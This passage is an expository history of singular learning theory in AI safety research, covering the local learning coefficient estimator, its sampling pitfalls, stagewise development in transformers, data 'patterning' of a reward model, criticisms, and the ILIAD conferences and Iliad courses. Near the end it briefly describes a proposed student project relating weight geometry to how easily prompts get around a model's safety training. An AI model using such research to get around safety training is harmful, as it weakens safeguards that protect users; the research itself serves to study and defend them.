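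The same update shows that the meetings had done little to change the organisation's staffing by then. Timaeus had six people: three in the core team, two research assistants and one research lead. It said it was held back by a lack of senior researchers able to choose research directions and lead projects. At its launch in October, it had made the same complaint about AI safety as a whole. Furman, the only Amsterdam speaker who had since joined the staff, came as a research assistant.

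Three months is too short to judge by, since established academics rarely change their research that fast and hardly ever leave a permanent post to do so. The founders had not given up on meetings about a year after Oxford, when Hoogland said in AXRP's *38.2* (2024) that running events was still part of the outreach strategy. But the meetings could only introduce people to the work, and Timaeus had little to offer a senior scientist who wanted to stay. By its own account, it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety research, and in February 2024 it had enough money to last until October.

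## The research that followed and the objections to it

Most of the experiments that the founders of Timaeus planned in 2023 depended on the estimator that the Amsterdam visitors studied, which estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes volumes in a space that may have millions of dimensions, and nobody can resolve the singularities of a modern network by hand. Lau and colleagues found a way to approximate the LLC with a computation much like ordinary training.

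### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues start with a trained network, whose weights are w∗, then sample nearby weights and measure how much worse they perform on average. If the weights can change in many directions without hurting performance, the samples typically perform almost as well as w∗ and the estimate is low.

The definition of the LLC uses a small ball around w∗, which is awkward to enforce in a computation. Lau and colleagues replace it with a soft tether. They draw neighbours w with probability proportional to

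exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w∗|²).

The first term favours low loss, and β = 1/log n flattens the posterior, as in the WBIC. The second penalises distance from w∗, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w∗ and adds random noise:

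change in w = (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w∗ − w)] + noise of variance ε.

Here ε is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on the batch. Without the noise, the weights would settle at a low point. With it they keep wandering, and the places where they spend their time reflect the shape of the region. The researcher discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, and computes

LLC estimate = nβ·(average loss − loss at w∗).

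With a million training examples, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the neighbours' average loss is 0.001 above the loss at w∗, the estimate is about 72. Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of λ because the mean excess loss under the flattened posterior is λ/(nβ), by the same calculation that justifies the WBIC. Each sampling step takes roughly as much computation as a training step, so the method is practical for large networks.

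Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another and have no ReLUs. Miki Aoyagi, a speaker at the 2011 workshop, had worked out the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and the estimates stayed close to those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Deep linear networks are a favourable case, because their loss is a polynomial and therefore analytic.

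Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs and so could not distinguish them. Because nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, they treat such estimates as useful for comparing similar networks and don't rely on the absolute values.

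### Where the estimate can go wrong

The result depends on the tether. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out the case of a quadratic loss, where a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. A steep direction contributes the expected half and a flat one contributes nothing, but directions in between count partially. With nβ at 72,400 and γ at 100, a direction with curvature 0.0014 contributes a quarter. A large network has directions of every curvature, so changing γ changes the answer.

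A second difficulty is that training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. If lower points lie nearby, the sampler moves toward them, and the estimate comes out too low or even negative. For a single direction with curvature 1, a weak tether and nβ again at 72,400, Ji and colleagues' formula gives a negative value when w∗ is more than about 0.004 from the minimum. Chen and colleagues got negative values at the most degenerate points of their toy model, although the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

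SGLD is also only an approximation. Its convergence results apply to a step size that shrinks during sampling, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the estimator to reinforcement learning. There is no such guarantee for the fixed step size that researchers normally use. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that when the correct value is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the sampler has converged, and tuning it takes a lot of work.

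The settings may have to be tuned again for each network. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), careful calibration gave an LLC of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network. Fixed settings applied to a network with a different activation function gave 157 ± 57, a nearly useless estimate. For a single inactive unit, no setting gave a positive value. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for comparing samplers, which the field needed because almost every later measurement uses a sampler.

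### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues published their analysis of the summit's toy model in October 2023. They could work out its learning coefficients exactly, so their main result did not depend on SGLD.

Their model compresses six features into two hidden numbers. It has 18 parameters, since each feature has an arrow with two coordinates and a bias. Chen and colleagues proved that arrangements with the arrows at the corners of a regular polygon are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. The pentagon ignores one feature, leaving four free directions: the two coordinates of that feature's arrow, its bias, and the rotation of the whole figure. Its λ is therefore (18 − 4)/2 = 7. In the hexagon, only the rotation is free, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon's loss is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482.

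The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon as data accumulate, and Chen and colleagues calculated that the move should happen at about 600 examples. To check, they generated ten datasets of each size, drew parameters from the posterior with a more exact sampler than SGLD, and sorted the samples by polygon. The posterior switched between 600 and 700 examples, though the sorting became unreliable below about 400. The formula is asymptotic, so it was not guaranteed to be even roughly right at a few hundred examples.

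Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, pausing at the values of the known critical points, and each fall came with a rise in the estimated LLC. This is the pattern the theory suggests. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition they had confirmed in the posterior.

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever SGD jumps between two arrangements, the posterior also has a transition between the same two, though the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for those two. The support is weaker than it sounds because seven of the eight jumps they list began at variants of the square, where the model's loss is not analytic and the theory doesn't strictly apply. They had also started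 many of the runs near a square to make jumps easier to observe.

### Stages in small transformers

That same month, commenters on the Timaeus announcement objected that nobody had shown such transitions outside toy models. Chen and colleagues' paper did not provide that evidence. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) was the first serious reply.

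They trained two transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression from examples in its input. It saw several input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, then had to predict the output for a new input. For both, they estimated the LLC at many points in training and divided the run into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after making these divisions.

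| Training steps | Changes in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token (word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Starts to use word position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token start to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and earlier text starts to improve its predictions |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

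The regression model first learned to ignore its examples and predict zero, the best guess without context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many of the weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant in the fifth and last stage, as with the language model.

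Anyone who searches a training run for changes will find some, so the match between stages and changes could partly result from the search itself. This is less likely because training again from different random starting points produced similar stages, and because ordinary measures of curvature did not show the same boundaries in the regression model.

The LLC unexpectedly fell in the third stage of the language model and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model. In the usual account of Bayesian transitions, λ rises as the loss falls. The formula allows λ to fall while the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They also left it to later work to show that changes in the LLC cause changes in the network. In the final version of the paper, they replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

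Later research partly answered the commenters' objection. Small transformers trained on real text do develop in recognisable stages, and the LLC detects most of them without researchers knowing in advance what to look for. Nobody has shown that these stages are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They last for thousands of training steps, and Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models to change even more gradually, with only brief pauses between stages. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written to invite mathematicians into the field, nevertheless describes the LLC as jumping at discrete moments, which fits the toy model better than the transformers.

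A later experiment came closer to the textbook mechanism. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained regression models on a limited collection of hidden rules. With a moderate number of rules, the models first learned ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, and later specialised in the rules from their training set. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, in which training first favours the simpler general solution and later the specialised one, which fits the training data better. Their LLC measurements supported this explanation. The result is uncomfortable for alignment because the models lost the solution that would have worked on new rules.

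### Measuring the parts of a network

One LLC for a whole network can show that something changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues held most of the network fixed and sampled only the weights of one attention head. They could also change the data used to measure the loss, for example to measure a head's complexity on computer code alone. In the two-layer language models from the earlier study, the heads' LLCs started out similar and separated during training. By the end of training, heads with simple tasks, such as induction or matching brackets, had low values, and heads that had memorised many short phrases had high ones.

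In April 2025, *Structural Inference* introduced susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small change. Here the change is a slight shift in the training data, and the response is the change in some property of the network, averaged over the posterior near its weights. The property is usually how much the loss rises when only one attention head's weights vary.

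Retraining the network for every possible push would be far too expensive, but the response can be read from samples of a single posterior. Shifting a fraction h of the data towards a particular example multiplies the weight of each sampled w by about exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), where ΔL(w) is the loss on that example minus the loss on the data as a whole. Differentiating the average of the property φ at h = 0, and dividing by nβ, gives

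susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where Cov is the covariance over the samples. Suppose there are just two equally likely samples, with φ = 0.1 at the first and 0.3 at the second, and that ΔL is 0.01 below its average at the first and 0.01 above it at the second. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the susceptibility is −0.001. Adding more of the example favours the first sample, and the average of φ falls.

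In the 3-million-parameter model, this was enough to separate the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) turned the susceptibilities of many tokens into a map and followed it through training. Tokens of the same kind ended up in similar places on the maps of four models trained from different starting points. This supports the agenda's early comparison of networks to mice with the same organs.

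Researchers then applied the method to Pythia, a public family of language models released with copies saved during training. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in the 14-million-parameter version. Of these, 50.8% match features found by sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate concepts. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Agreement on about half the clusters is good evidence that the two methods detect something real, but the other half could be discoveries or noise.

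Bayesian influence functions use almost the same formula to find which training examples affect a particular output. Classical influence functions estimate this by inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible when the network has flat directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inversion with a covariance over samples near the trained weights, and shows that the classical method, with a standard correction, is a first approximation to it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used the same covariance to detect unusual behaviour in networks.

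In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Hoogland (2025) predicted that influence changes as a network develops and can reverse. For example, pictures of robins might help a network recognise salmon while it is learning what animals are, then hinder it once it has to tell birds from fish. Hoogland found such reversals, along with sharp peaks in influence, in a toy model that learned a hierarchy of categories. In language models, Hoogland found that influence between tokens shifted in line with the models' known stages of development. Measuring influence only in the finished network would miss these changes.

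*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates the LLC to how far one can compress a network. Its main theorem concerns a code that describes first a model and then the data given that model. The unavoidable overhead of such a code depends on the LLC, so a network with a lower LLC has a shorter description. The experiments used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest in this line of work before 2026.

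### An independent test on a larger model

Almost all of this evidence came from Timaeus and its collaborators, but Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an outside test in November 2026. They studied how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses the right closing bracket in a nested sequence, a task with a known solution. They first identified, without using any geometry, the 26 components that carry out the task, mainly by removing components and observing how performance suffered. Then they measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training.

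In the finished model, ranking components by estimated LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by the damage from removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation). The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the relevant components there. During training, changes in a component's average curvature also correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical component's importance gave 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model.

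Two further results are more troubling for SLT. *Structural Inference* named sampling quality as its method's main limitation, but expected no major obstacles in larger models because SGLD scales well. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they used a tether strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the tether.

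When the researchers kept the samples where predictions stayed the same, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one representative setting, everything beyond ordinary curvature made up 0.032% of the estimate. Curvature still shows how many directions are nearly flat, which is much of what λ measures in simple cases, but researchers could already measure it before SLT. The estimate also didn't settle on a definite value as they reduced the sampling temperature, because the model had directions of every degree of steepness. These results come from one model and one artificial task, so they don't refute the earlier work, but anyone who reports an LLC for a large network should compare it with plain curvature.

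### Changing a model through its data

The formula for susceptibilities predicts how a change in the data will alter a network, so one can also choose an alteration and solve for the data that should produce it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) named this approach after the way chemical signals guide a developing embryo.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to it, then trained new models that counted those tokens zero, one, two or four times as heavily as usual, with four models for each setting. The induction heads hardly formed when the tokens counted for nothing. They formed earlier when the tokens counted four times as much, and those models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. This is what one would hope, but a researcher might have guessed that removing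 repeated text from training would suppress induction heads, since they copy repeated text.

Their second experiment is a better test. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, so a model could reach perfect accuracy on this data either by checking the nesting or by counting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had warned about this situation in *You Are What You Eat*. The left-out sequences reveal which rule a model has learned, since only a model that checks nesting will reject them.

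When two solutions fit the data equally well, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, then trained 100 new models on each version of the data. With the original data, the models averaged 31% on the left-out sequences. Adding almost nested sequences lowered the average to 0.4%, and all 100 models counted brackets. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to about 50%.

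Both rules give the same answer on all the added sequences, so the sequences contained no information about which rule was wanted. However, the second intervention worked for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for the one that checks nesting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that is exact only for very small changes. Engineers could not yet rely on this method to predict what an intervention will do inside a model.

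After the merger, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used Gemma 2 as a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can train on the scores. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this preference by pairing right and wrong answers in different styles. The right answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy part, plainer in the Hard part, and matched in style to the wrong answer in the Normal part.

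Wang and colleagues computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, chosen to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained the model with them. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, which shrank the gap between the two parts from about 45 points to 17 and barely changed the overall score. The fall on Easy is not in itself a failure, because style helps the model there, and a model that ignored style would lose that help.

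Accuracy also dropped on harmless requests that a model should answer, by 44 points on Easy and 17 on Normal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the diagnosis with a further experiment. Their diagnosis shows the usefulness of attaching weights to individual examples that a person can read. The same weights also worked, without recalculation, for the 2-billion and 27-billion parameter versions of Gemma 2.

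The headline figure needs some caution because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to test the result. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, which they had also consulted when choosing their settings. SteerRM, a competing method that edits a model's internal features, had gained 13.2 points on Hard with a different model. Patterning is therefore competitive on a practical problem. It is still unclear how much of its success depends on SLT, though simply reweighting by length did far worse in the same study.

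### Skalse's criticism

In November 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued in *My criticism of singular learning theory* that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. This objection went further than doubts about transitions or samplers, because Hoogland had promised such an explanation in the title of his introduction.

Watanabe's theorem explains why Bayesian predictions on new data are better when λ is small, but λ depends on the function to be learned as well as on the model. To explain why networks do well on photographs or text, researchers also need to know why the functions behind that data have a small λ in those networks.

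Two models with a single weight illustrate the gap. One multiplies its input by w² and the other by 1 − w², with w between −1 and 1. Both can represent any slope from 0 to 1, so they contain the same functions. If the true slope is 0, the first model's excess loss is proportional to w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4, while the second has ordinary quadratic minima at w = 1 and w = −1, which give λ = 1/2. If the true slope is 1, the two values are swapped. SLT describes both models correctly, but it gives no reason to expect real networks to resemble the one that suits real data.

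The link between the LLC and compression does not close this gap. It shows that a low λ means a short description relative to the network, and the two models above differ in which function has the shorter description.

A fuller reply would have to show that degenerate parameters correspond to programs that are simple in some independent sense. *Programs as Singularities*, the paper that grew out of the questions at Wytham Abbey, is a step toward this. Murfet and Troiani argue that the codes of typical Turing machines are highly degenerate, and that a program's structure appears in the correlations between influence functions, which here measure how the machine responds to small errors in its code. For example, if a machine processes separate parts of its input independently, that independence is visible in the geometry. As they point out, there is no general definition of a program's internal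 structure to test the claim against, so their evidence consists of worked examples, such as a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Nobody has extended the result from Turing machines to trained networks.

The bracket experiment suggests a more modest reply to Skalse's criticism. Wang and Murfet measured which rule is simpler for a transformer rather than deriving it from first principles. They then changed it and predicted the direction in which generalisation would move, including on sequences unlike the training data, which Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover. A theory can be useful in this way without explaining why networks generalise, and Skalse's criticism still stands on that question.

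### Bayesian theory and gradient training

The oldest objection, which Murfet raised when Gietelink Oldenziel first wrote to him, is that the theorems describe the posterior but engineers use SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which the two roughly agree. The steps must be small, each batch must be a tiny part of the data, and the gradient noise must vary slowly with the weights.

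The last condition is doubtful near singularities. In the two-weight network whose correct output is always zero, every example's gradient vanishes on both lines of perfect parameters. SGD has no noise there, so it stops at the first point it reaches on either line, whereas a Bayesian sampler would keep moving along the lines. Errors in real data would restore some of the noise unevenly.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that once SGLD with a small learning rate has reached the perfect parameters, it drifts from less singular ones towards more singular ones, and the pull grows without limit as it approaches them. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region widens towards the crossing, so SGLD drifts that way. This explains how a noisy, step-by-step method can come to favour the same solutions as the posterior. But SGLD adds noise that ordinary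 training lacks, and the paper notes that networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether training behaves like the posterior. SGD never made the posterior's move from pentagon to hexagon. In the bracket task, however, Wang and Murfet used the posterior to predict the effects of changing the data, and ordinary training mostly confirmed their predictions. They still write that the correspondence "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

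Much of the later research avoids the problem by using the posterior only to examine the landscape around a trained network's weights, regardless of how SGD reached them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, treats the neighbourhood of those weights as a "local Bayesian model" and studies the network through it. LLC curves, susceptibilities and influence functions can all be interpreted this way, and for them the quality of the sampler matters more than the theory of SGD.

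The alignment argument in *You Are What You Eat* is harder to defend. It warns that training may select a simplified version of the intended behaviour, which applies to real systems only if SGD favours simpler solutions, as the posterior does. The bracket experiments make this plausible for small transformers that could learn either of two known rules, but nobody has tested it in a large language model.

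## Conferences and teaching from 2024 to 2026

After 2023, the largest meetings for mathematicians interested in alignment broadened beyond SLT. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the summit's four organisers, helped start ILIAD, a Berkeley conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. The organisation behind it, Iliad, later added courses and fellowships.

### Three editions of ILIAD

| Edition | Dates | Attendance | Programme |
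|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | about 120 | Five tracks, plus sessions that participants proposed |
| ODYSSEY | 25 to 29 August 2025 | more than 100 | Sessions that participants proposed, plus talks on accepted papers |
| AENEID | 3 to 7 August 2026 | 150 to 200 planned | Sessions that participants proposed |

The first edition drew about three times as many people as had come to Berkeley in person for the summit. The organisers chose Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, for all three editions. Tickets were free, and people could ask for help with travel or accommodation. None of the three announcements names the funder. Everyone had to apply, and in 2024 the organisers told one unsuccessful applicant that they had many more applications than places.

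ILIAD announced five tracks for its first edition. Hoogland led the SLT track, and Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction pioneered by the physicist James Crutchfield. Daniel Hermann's track covered agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents reason, want things and cooperate. Tom Everitt's covered causal incentives, which uses models of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, led a track on how these subjects fit together.

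These theories suit different kinds of mathematician. A probabilist, for example, could start work on computational mechanics, which studies what a predictor has to remember, without first learning about singularities. Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or state B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 should give A a probability of 0.82 at the next step, and 0.88 after a second 1. That probability is all the observer needs to remember from the past. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the course materials that Iliad published in 2026 cover evidence that transformers trained on such sequences learn this geometry.

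In *Announcing ILIAD2*, ILIAD (2025) added debate, which is closer to theoretical computer science, to the list of topics. In a debate, one AI system might state the sum of a million numbers, too many for a human judge to add up, along with the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the sums of the halves do not add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of them is wrong. A second system points to a wrong one, and the first must split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, a single number is in dispute, and the judge looks it up.

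SLT was one of five tracks at ILIAD in 2024, and Murfet and Hoogland were two of the eleven speakers announced. They were also two of the fourteen people listed on the 2025 homepage, which survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. These counts are only a rough guide to SLT's place in the programme, because when participants propose the sessions, a subject's share depends on who offers to speak.

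### One theory or several

The summit's design suited teaching because the Primer gave everyone the same five days of background before the research talks began. At ILIAD, someone who divided five days equally among the five tracks would get one day of SLT. A participant could instead spend the whole conference on one subject, but newcomers are least able to propose a session or judge which to attend. The 2024 organisers acknowledged that so much freedom could be scary and promised plenty of organised sessions. The announcements for 2025 and 2026 describe the programme simply as participant-led.

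A wider conference has a different advantage for recruitment. A mathematician who came to the summit and decided that SLT would not help with alignment had little reason to stay, but at ILIAD the same person could attend sessions on other approaches. Advocates of SLT also had to explain it to mathematicians working on the same problem with other tools, who are a harder audience than people who have travelled to learn the theory. The advantage disappears if visitors only attend the track nearest their old field.

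In a comment under *Research Reflections* (2025), one of ILIAD's organisers wrote that it began from a sense that research directions had more in common than people assumed. The essay gives this some support. The essayist, who had worked on AI safety for a decade and wrote papers for both of the first two editions, had seen collaborators drift apart for most of that time and now saw their ideas converging. At the 2025 conference, Sam Eisenstat's paper on the nature of concepts extended mathematics from Wentworth's programme, although Eisenstat disagreed with some of Wentworth's philosophy. The essayist had long found Wentworth's work interesting in the abstract, and wanted to use it after reading Eisenstat's paper.

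But the essay dates the change to the spring of 2025, at a single-subject conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. The decisive event was a conversation with Scott Garrabrant about a talk that the author had been giving for a year. ILIAD then provided an occasion to write the ideas up. SLT is not part of this account. The convergence was among people who already worked on neighbouring problems about agents and abstraction, so it is weak evidence that bringing geometers and decision theorists together produces joint work.

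### Praise from Wentworth, and the reaction

The best-known assessment of the first conference is in *The Field of AI Alignment* by Wentworth (2024), one of its track leaders. He argued that most alignment researchers had drifted towards problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems matter. He blamed recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. In his experience, seeing where to start on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He gave the ILIAD attendees as an example of people who can, and wanted recruits like them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

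This is the bluntest version of the argument for bringing in established scientists. Wentworth based it on his own impressions, and he was not a neutral judge of a conference he had helped to run. Later reviewers on LessWrong were divided. One marked the post down, objecting that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants and that his complaint was largely a difference in taste. The same reviewer noted that people at ILIAD were also split, with Kosoy liking the post and Gietelink Oldenziel thinking that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he dismissed.

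A more favourable reviewer questioned Wentworth's assumption that useful researchers must face the central problem directly. The reviewer thought that people with good research taste could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, inviting a geometer to a workshop without mentioning alignment, as the Amsterdam organisers did in 2023, does little harm. But if Wentworth is right, the geometer will probably produce good mathematics that doesn't help with the hard part of alignment.

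### Publishing the results

ILIAD's organisers started their own proceedings because academics who spend a summer on alignment usually need a publication from it, and the organisers thought existing journals were poorly suited to abstract and long-term alignment work. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, ILIAD (2025) described the distrust between academics and alignment researchers that the proceedings were meant to reduce. Some academics considered alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers considered academic work slow, incremental and too concerned with credentials.

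The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two submissions to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they aimed to take two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and double that for an exceptional one. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper, telling readers what they would have liked to know before reading it.

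The new rules were a sensible response to the first issue's faults, but the proceedings were of limited use to SLT. The organisers said they wanted to avoid subjects that other venues already reviewed well, and gave almost all interpretability as the example. Much of the experimental work on the LLC is interpretability. The proceedings were also non-archival, which let authors publish the same paper elsewhere but makes the proceedings count for less on an academic CV. By 2026 Iliad was helping to set up a full alignment journal. In the discussion under *An Alignment Journal*, one of the people involved called the ILIAD conferences a precursor, useful mainly for their experiments in paying reviewers.

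### Iliad's courses and fellowships

Iliad began teaching with a six-week residency that it ran with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, applications were due by 2 November 2025. Mathematicians and physicists would work with a mentor towards a research proposal, either in London or remotely, and would receive between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority.

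Iliad's *Announcement* describes the residency as a pilot for two in-person programmes. The Intensive is a month of teaching, and the Fellowship is three months of research with a mentor. The residency suited established academics better in some ways. A professor could perhaps fit its six weeks of remote work around a job, and its higher stipend recognised seniority. The Intensive pays everyone $5,000 and runs from 10am to 6pm every weekday.

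The first Intensive ran in London in April 2026, with 16 participants from 40 applicants. Iliad looked mainly for mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The standard was well below Wentworth's benchmark of a physics postdoc. Iliad told one prospective applicant, who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and was self-taught in linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have been enough for the April cohort.

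One of the 19 days in the published materials covers SLT. The module first describes degeneracy in three ways: through the map from weights to functions, through the Fisher information matrix, and through the curvature of the loss. These do not always identify the same degeneracies. For example, a model might have one weight, w, and multiply its input by w³, when the correct output is always zero. Each value of w gives a different function, so the map from weights to functions shows no degeneracy. But the function barely changes as w passes through zero, so the Fisher information vanishes there. The loss is proportional to w⁶, so its curvature also vanishes at zero.

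Curvature alone doesn't measure how flat the loss is, however, since w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0. The module therefore uses the LLC, which is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. The day ends with the free energy formula. Two days later in the syllabus, the module on data attribution uses degeneracy again to explain where classical influence functions fail.

The module's summary does not mention resolution of singularities or any other algebraic geometry, which was on the Primer's list of topics. Leaving it out is reasonable in a one-day module where many of the students are physicists, and it makes SLT easier to teach as one tool among several. But the geometry drew Murfet to the subject, and a geometer on the Intensive would have to find it on their own.

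Iliad reported that participants liked the April course overall and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics had not convinced everyone. A reader of the materials found a flaw in the agent foundations module. The module presented the argument that an agent with circular preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and concluded that an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. This does not follow, because an agent can avoid circular preferences and still have no ranking between some options. Another commenter agreed, but thought that most tasks people care about, such as making a profit, provide a ranking of every outcome.

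In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad added Intensives in August, September, October and November to those in April and June. At the size of the April cohort, the six courses would teach 96 people in a year, more than twice the summit's in-person attendance. The August course was due to begin at Lighthaven three days after the conference ended. Anyone who attended both would have heard the research discussions before the introduction, whereas the summit began with the introduction.

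The first Fellowship was to run in London from 7 September to 4 December, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) then announced three more, starting in October, November and December, arguing that little time remains before very capable AI and that people should enter the field as soon as possible. This urgency favours graduates who can start quickly over professors with teaching duties and doctoral students. Iliad's programmes mostly supply junior people, although Timaeus had argued in 2023 that the field was short of senior ones.

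### Seminars, student projects and academic meetings

People with permanent jobs can more easily join a seminar than leave work for a month. It is unclear, though, whether metauni's online SLT seminar continued after May 2025, or whether the University of Melbourne ever taught "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", the course Timaeus had planned. The Intensive covers much of what that course might have taught, but it cannot become part of a mathematics degree because it is run outside a university. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) is a recorded introduction for a general AI safety audience and uses the same steam-engine comparison as *You Are What You Eat*.

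Students have also met SLT at the London Geometry and Machine Learning summer school, where Sergio Estan Ruiz offered it as a group project in *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*. Estan Ruiz is a doctoral student at Imperial College London who came to machine learning from pure mathematics, through a thesis on topological data analysis, which studies the shape of datasets. The group would learn some of the theory and then choose an application. One suggestion was to fine-tune language models with different safety techniques and track the LLC as the weights change, to see whether changes in the LLC are related to how easily users can use prompts to get around the model's safety training. Another was to use susceptibilities to look for the internal structure behind refusals.

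The project is a good sign for research on the subject outside Timaeus, because its leader works in a university department and chose a safety question, apparently without prompting. The methods still come largely from Timaeus and its collaborators, who produced two of the three papers on the reading list, Hoogland and colleagues' study of stages in transformers and *Structural Inference*. A student group would also find it difficult to carry out the first suggestion well, because the sampler's settings could cause an apparent difference between two safety techniques.

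A Max Planck institute hosted the Singular Learning Theory Days in Dresden in October 2026, almost fifteen years after the workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics, so academic institutions have not entirely left SLT to alignment organisations. This was only one meeting, and alignment researchers may have attended it too. But a conference devoted to the theory can give a geometer more depth than ILIAD did, and a mathematician in 2026 could work on learning coefficients and discuss them with colleagues without first having to take a view on AI risk.

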